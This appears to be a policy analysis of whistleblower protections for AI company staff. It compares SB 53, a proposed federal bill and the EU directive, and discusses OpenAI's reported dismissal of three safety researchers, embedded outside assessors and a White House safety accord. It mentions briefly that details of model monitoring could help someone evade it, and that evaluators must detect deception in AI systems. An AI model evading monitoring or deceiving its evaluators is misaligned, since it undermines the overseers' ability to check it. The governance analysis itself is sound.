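The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. In the United States, Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in 2025. In June 2026, he and Senator Chris Coons offered a nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence bill.

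| | SB 53 | Federal bill | EU directive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who is protected | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former employees and independent contractors | Employees, contractors, job applicants, and people who work under a contractor |
| What they may report | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | A breach of federal law involving AI, a weakness that could let someone steal advanced AI, or a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger | A breach of the AI Act, or conduct that defeats its purpose |
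| Whom they may tell | The attorney general, a federal authority, or people inside the company who can deal with the problem | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, or people inside the company who can deal with the problem | The company, a public authority or, in limited cases, the public |
| What the employer must prove | That it would have acted anyway, by clear and convincing evidence | The same | That it had a justified reason, once the worker shows that she made a report and suffered harm |
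| Main remedies | Damages, court orders and legal fees | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages and legal costs | Compensation and interim relief under national law |

SB 53 has the narrowest definition of who may report a danger. Early drafts also covered contractors, according to the San Francisco Public Press article *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. The final definition is also vague. In the text on FindLaw, a critical safety incident includes theft of model weights that causes loss of property, so LawAI thinks a court could count everyone who works on information security. Other employees can still report breaches of SB 53, such as a misleading statement about risk, because California's general whistleblower law protects reports of illegality.

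SB 53's protection for reports of catastrophic risk also applies only to very large dangers. It wouldn't cover an employee who feared an accident that would kill 49 people. An employee who feared that criminals would use a model to hack hospitals wouldn't be covered either, because a cyberattack counts only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. The fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, so the employee's own lawsuit is the main deterrent.

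The federal bill has no such threshold and would also protect someone who reported that a hiring tool broke federal discrimination law. But the employee would have to show that the company failed to "appropriately respond" to a danger. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, want Congress to delete those words because an employer could use even a cosmetic response as a defence. They have a good case, since the employee often won't know what the company did with her warning.

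Double back pay may also be worth less than it sounds. An engineer on $400,000 a year who was out of work for 18 months would get $1.2 million plus interest. If she also lost $2 million in unvested shares, it is unsettled whether she could recover them.

The EU directive protects reports of breaches but not of lawful dangers. This gap matters less in Europe because the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so an employee who reports a serious danger that her company has ignored is probably also reporting a breach. The directive is also the only one of the three that expressly protects some disclosures to the public, for example when there is an imminent danger. It would be of doubtful use to someone dismissed in California by a Californian company.

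### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. By October 2, Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) had described reports that some material may have gone to an outside AI safety organisation. A week later, the Associated Press set out both sides of the dispute in a story ABC News carried as *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

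OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave few details.

The researchers dispute this. Korbak said the company told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, the evaluation group OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored. According to the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

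The public evidence doesn't settle which account is right, but even if the researchers' account is entirely accurate, current law may not have protected what they did. As safety researchers, they were probably covered employees under SB 53, which protects reports of a catastrophic danger to the attorney general or to a manager who can investigate it. METR is neither a public authority nor part of OpenAI, so a message to METR doesn't qualify, whatever it contains. California's general whistleblower law covers testimony to a public body conducting an investigation, but METR is a private nonprofit. The federal bill doesn't list outside evaluators either.

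OpenAI's defence also depends on who receives the report. SB 53 forbids a company to enforce a confidentiality policy against a protected disclosure, so OpenAI couldn't use its policy to punish a researcher for reporting to the attorney general, but it could use it to punish her for sending the same message to METR. If she told both, the company could argue that it had dismissed her only for telling METR.

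OpenAI has legitimate reasons to control what employees share. Details of how a company monitors its models could help someone evade the monitoring, and an employee can't always tell which details are dangerous. That risk justifies rules about how employees talk to an evaluator, but it is a weaker reason to leave employees unprotected when the company itself has asked the evaluator to investigate.

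### Assessors inside the companies

The three researchers also urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors into the company. The leading developers have all now promised some kind of outside assessment, though the terms differ.

In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its assessors. Each assessor works within a scope agreed with the company.

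Six companies made a broader promise when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on September 29. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers: internal controls, an internal team to check them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee. The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it morally binding.

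| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI's four assessors | White House Accord |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who chooses the assessor | Anthropic | OpenAI | Each company |
| What the company may hold back from publication | Narrow redactions, but it can't veto a report | Confidential information, and it can ask for a delay | No stated duty to publish |
| What follows from a bad finding | METR can publish it | The assessor can publish it | The board committee receives it and is supposed to ensure a fix |

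None of the assessors has the legal power to stop a release, which some proposed laws would give to the government.

In December the companies agreed on dates for the accord. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that they will hire an auditor by December 31 and have minimum internal standards in place by January 31, 2027. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying only that each company "will aim" to have its board committee meet by the end of January.

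### What a lawyer would ask of an auditor

Outside assessors of AI companies can be compared with financial auditors, whom American law holds to demanding standards. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned about $25 million for auditing the company in 2000 and $27 million for other services, so it had good reason not to upset its client. After Enron collapsed, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. At listed companies, independent directors now have to hire the auditor, the auditor can't sell the company most kinds of consulting, and a separate board inspects audit firms.

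If an auditor finds a serious illegal act and the company doesn't deal with it, the auditor must formally report it to the board. The board then has one business day to tell the SEC, and if it doesn't, the auditor must. Under the accord, by contrast, the board doesn't have to report the finding to anyone.

The accord also lets companies decide what its auditors check, which Wheeler (2026) objects to in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*. A company that picks its auditor and writes the standards can easily arrange to pass. People who sell audits also see this problem. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors, and *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026) warns that careless firms could undercut careful ones. Both writers would gain from rules that kept out cheap competitors, but their worry is reasonable because a customer that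 wants only a certificate will tend to buy the cheapest audit.

Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners who work inside large banks. The access may be similar, but bank examiners work for the government, and a bank can't choose them or send them away. METR has access only as long as Anthropic allows it, even if Anthropic doesn't pay METR. In one respect METR's terms are better for the public, because bank examiners' reports are normally confidential.

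Safety researchers have some reason to accept less independence than a lawyer would want. Few organisations can test a frontier model well, and a formally independent auditor who doesn't understand deception in AI systems would find very little. OpenAI chose SecureBio as an assessor, and SecureBio still found a weakness that the company fixed. Letting companies choose their assessors is least reliable when a finding would be expensive to act on, and those are the findings the public most needs to hear about.

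Outside assessors' staff have little legal protection as whistleblowers. An evaluator who sees a developer misreport test results to a regulator usually isn't the developer's employee or contractor, so Gitau and colleagues think the federal bill wouldn't cover her. They would extend it to anyone who gets access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement. The EU directive may already protect the evaluator if her employer is the developer's contractor.

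Assessors also need employees to talk to them. Six people with full access to a company's systems could still miss a problem that dozens of its engineers know about, and those engineers will be more careful with METR after Korbak's account of his dismissal. Legislators could extend whistleblower protection to employees who report to outside assessors. Companies might respond by letting fewer assessors in, so the change would work best alongside a law that made assessment compulsory. US Congress' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a draft bill, puts independent verification and whistleblower protection in the same subtitle.

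Legislators would also have to decide which organisations whistleblowers could disclose to with legal protection. California took a step towards this in September 2026, when Governor Newsom signed laws creating state systems to certify independent AI evaluators and register AI auditors, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The state could now protect disclosures to certified evaluators without protecting disclosures to every group that calls itself an evaluator.
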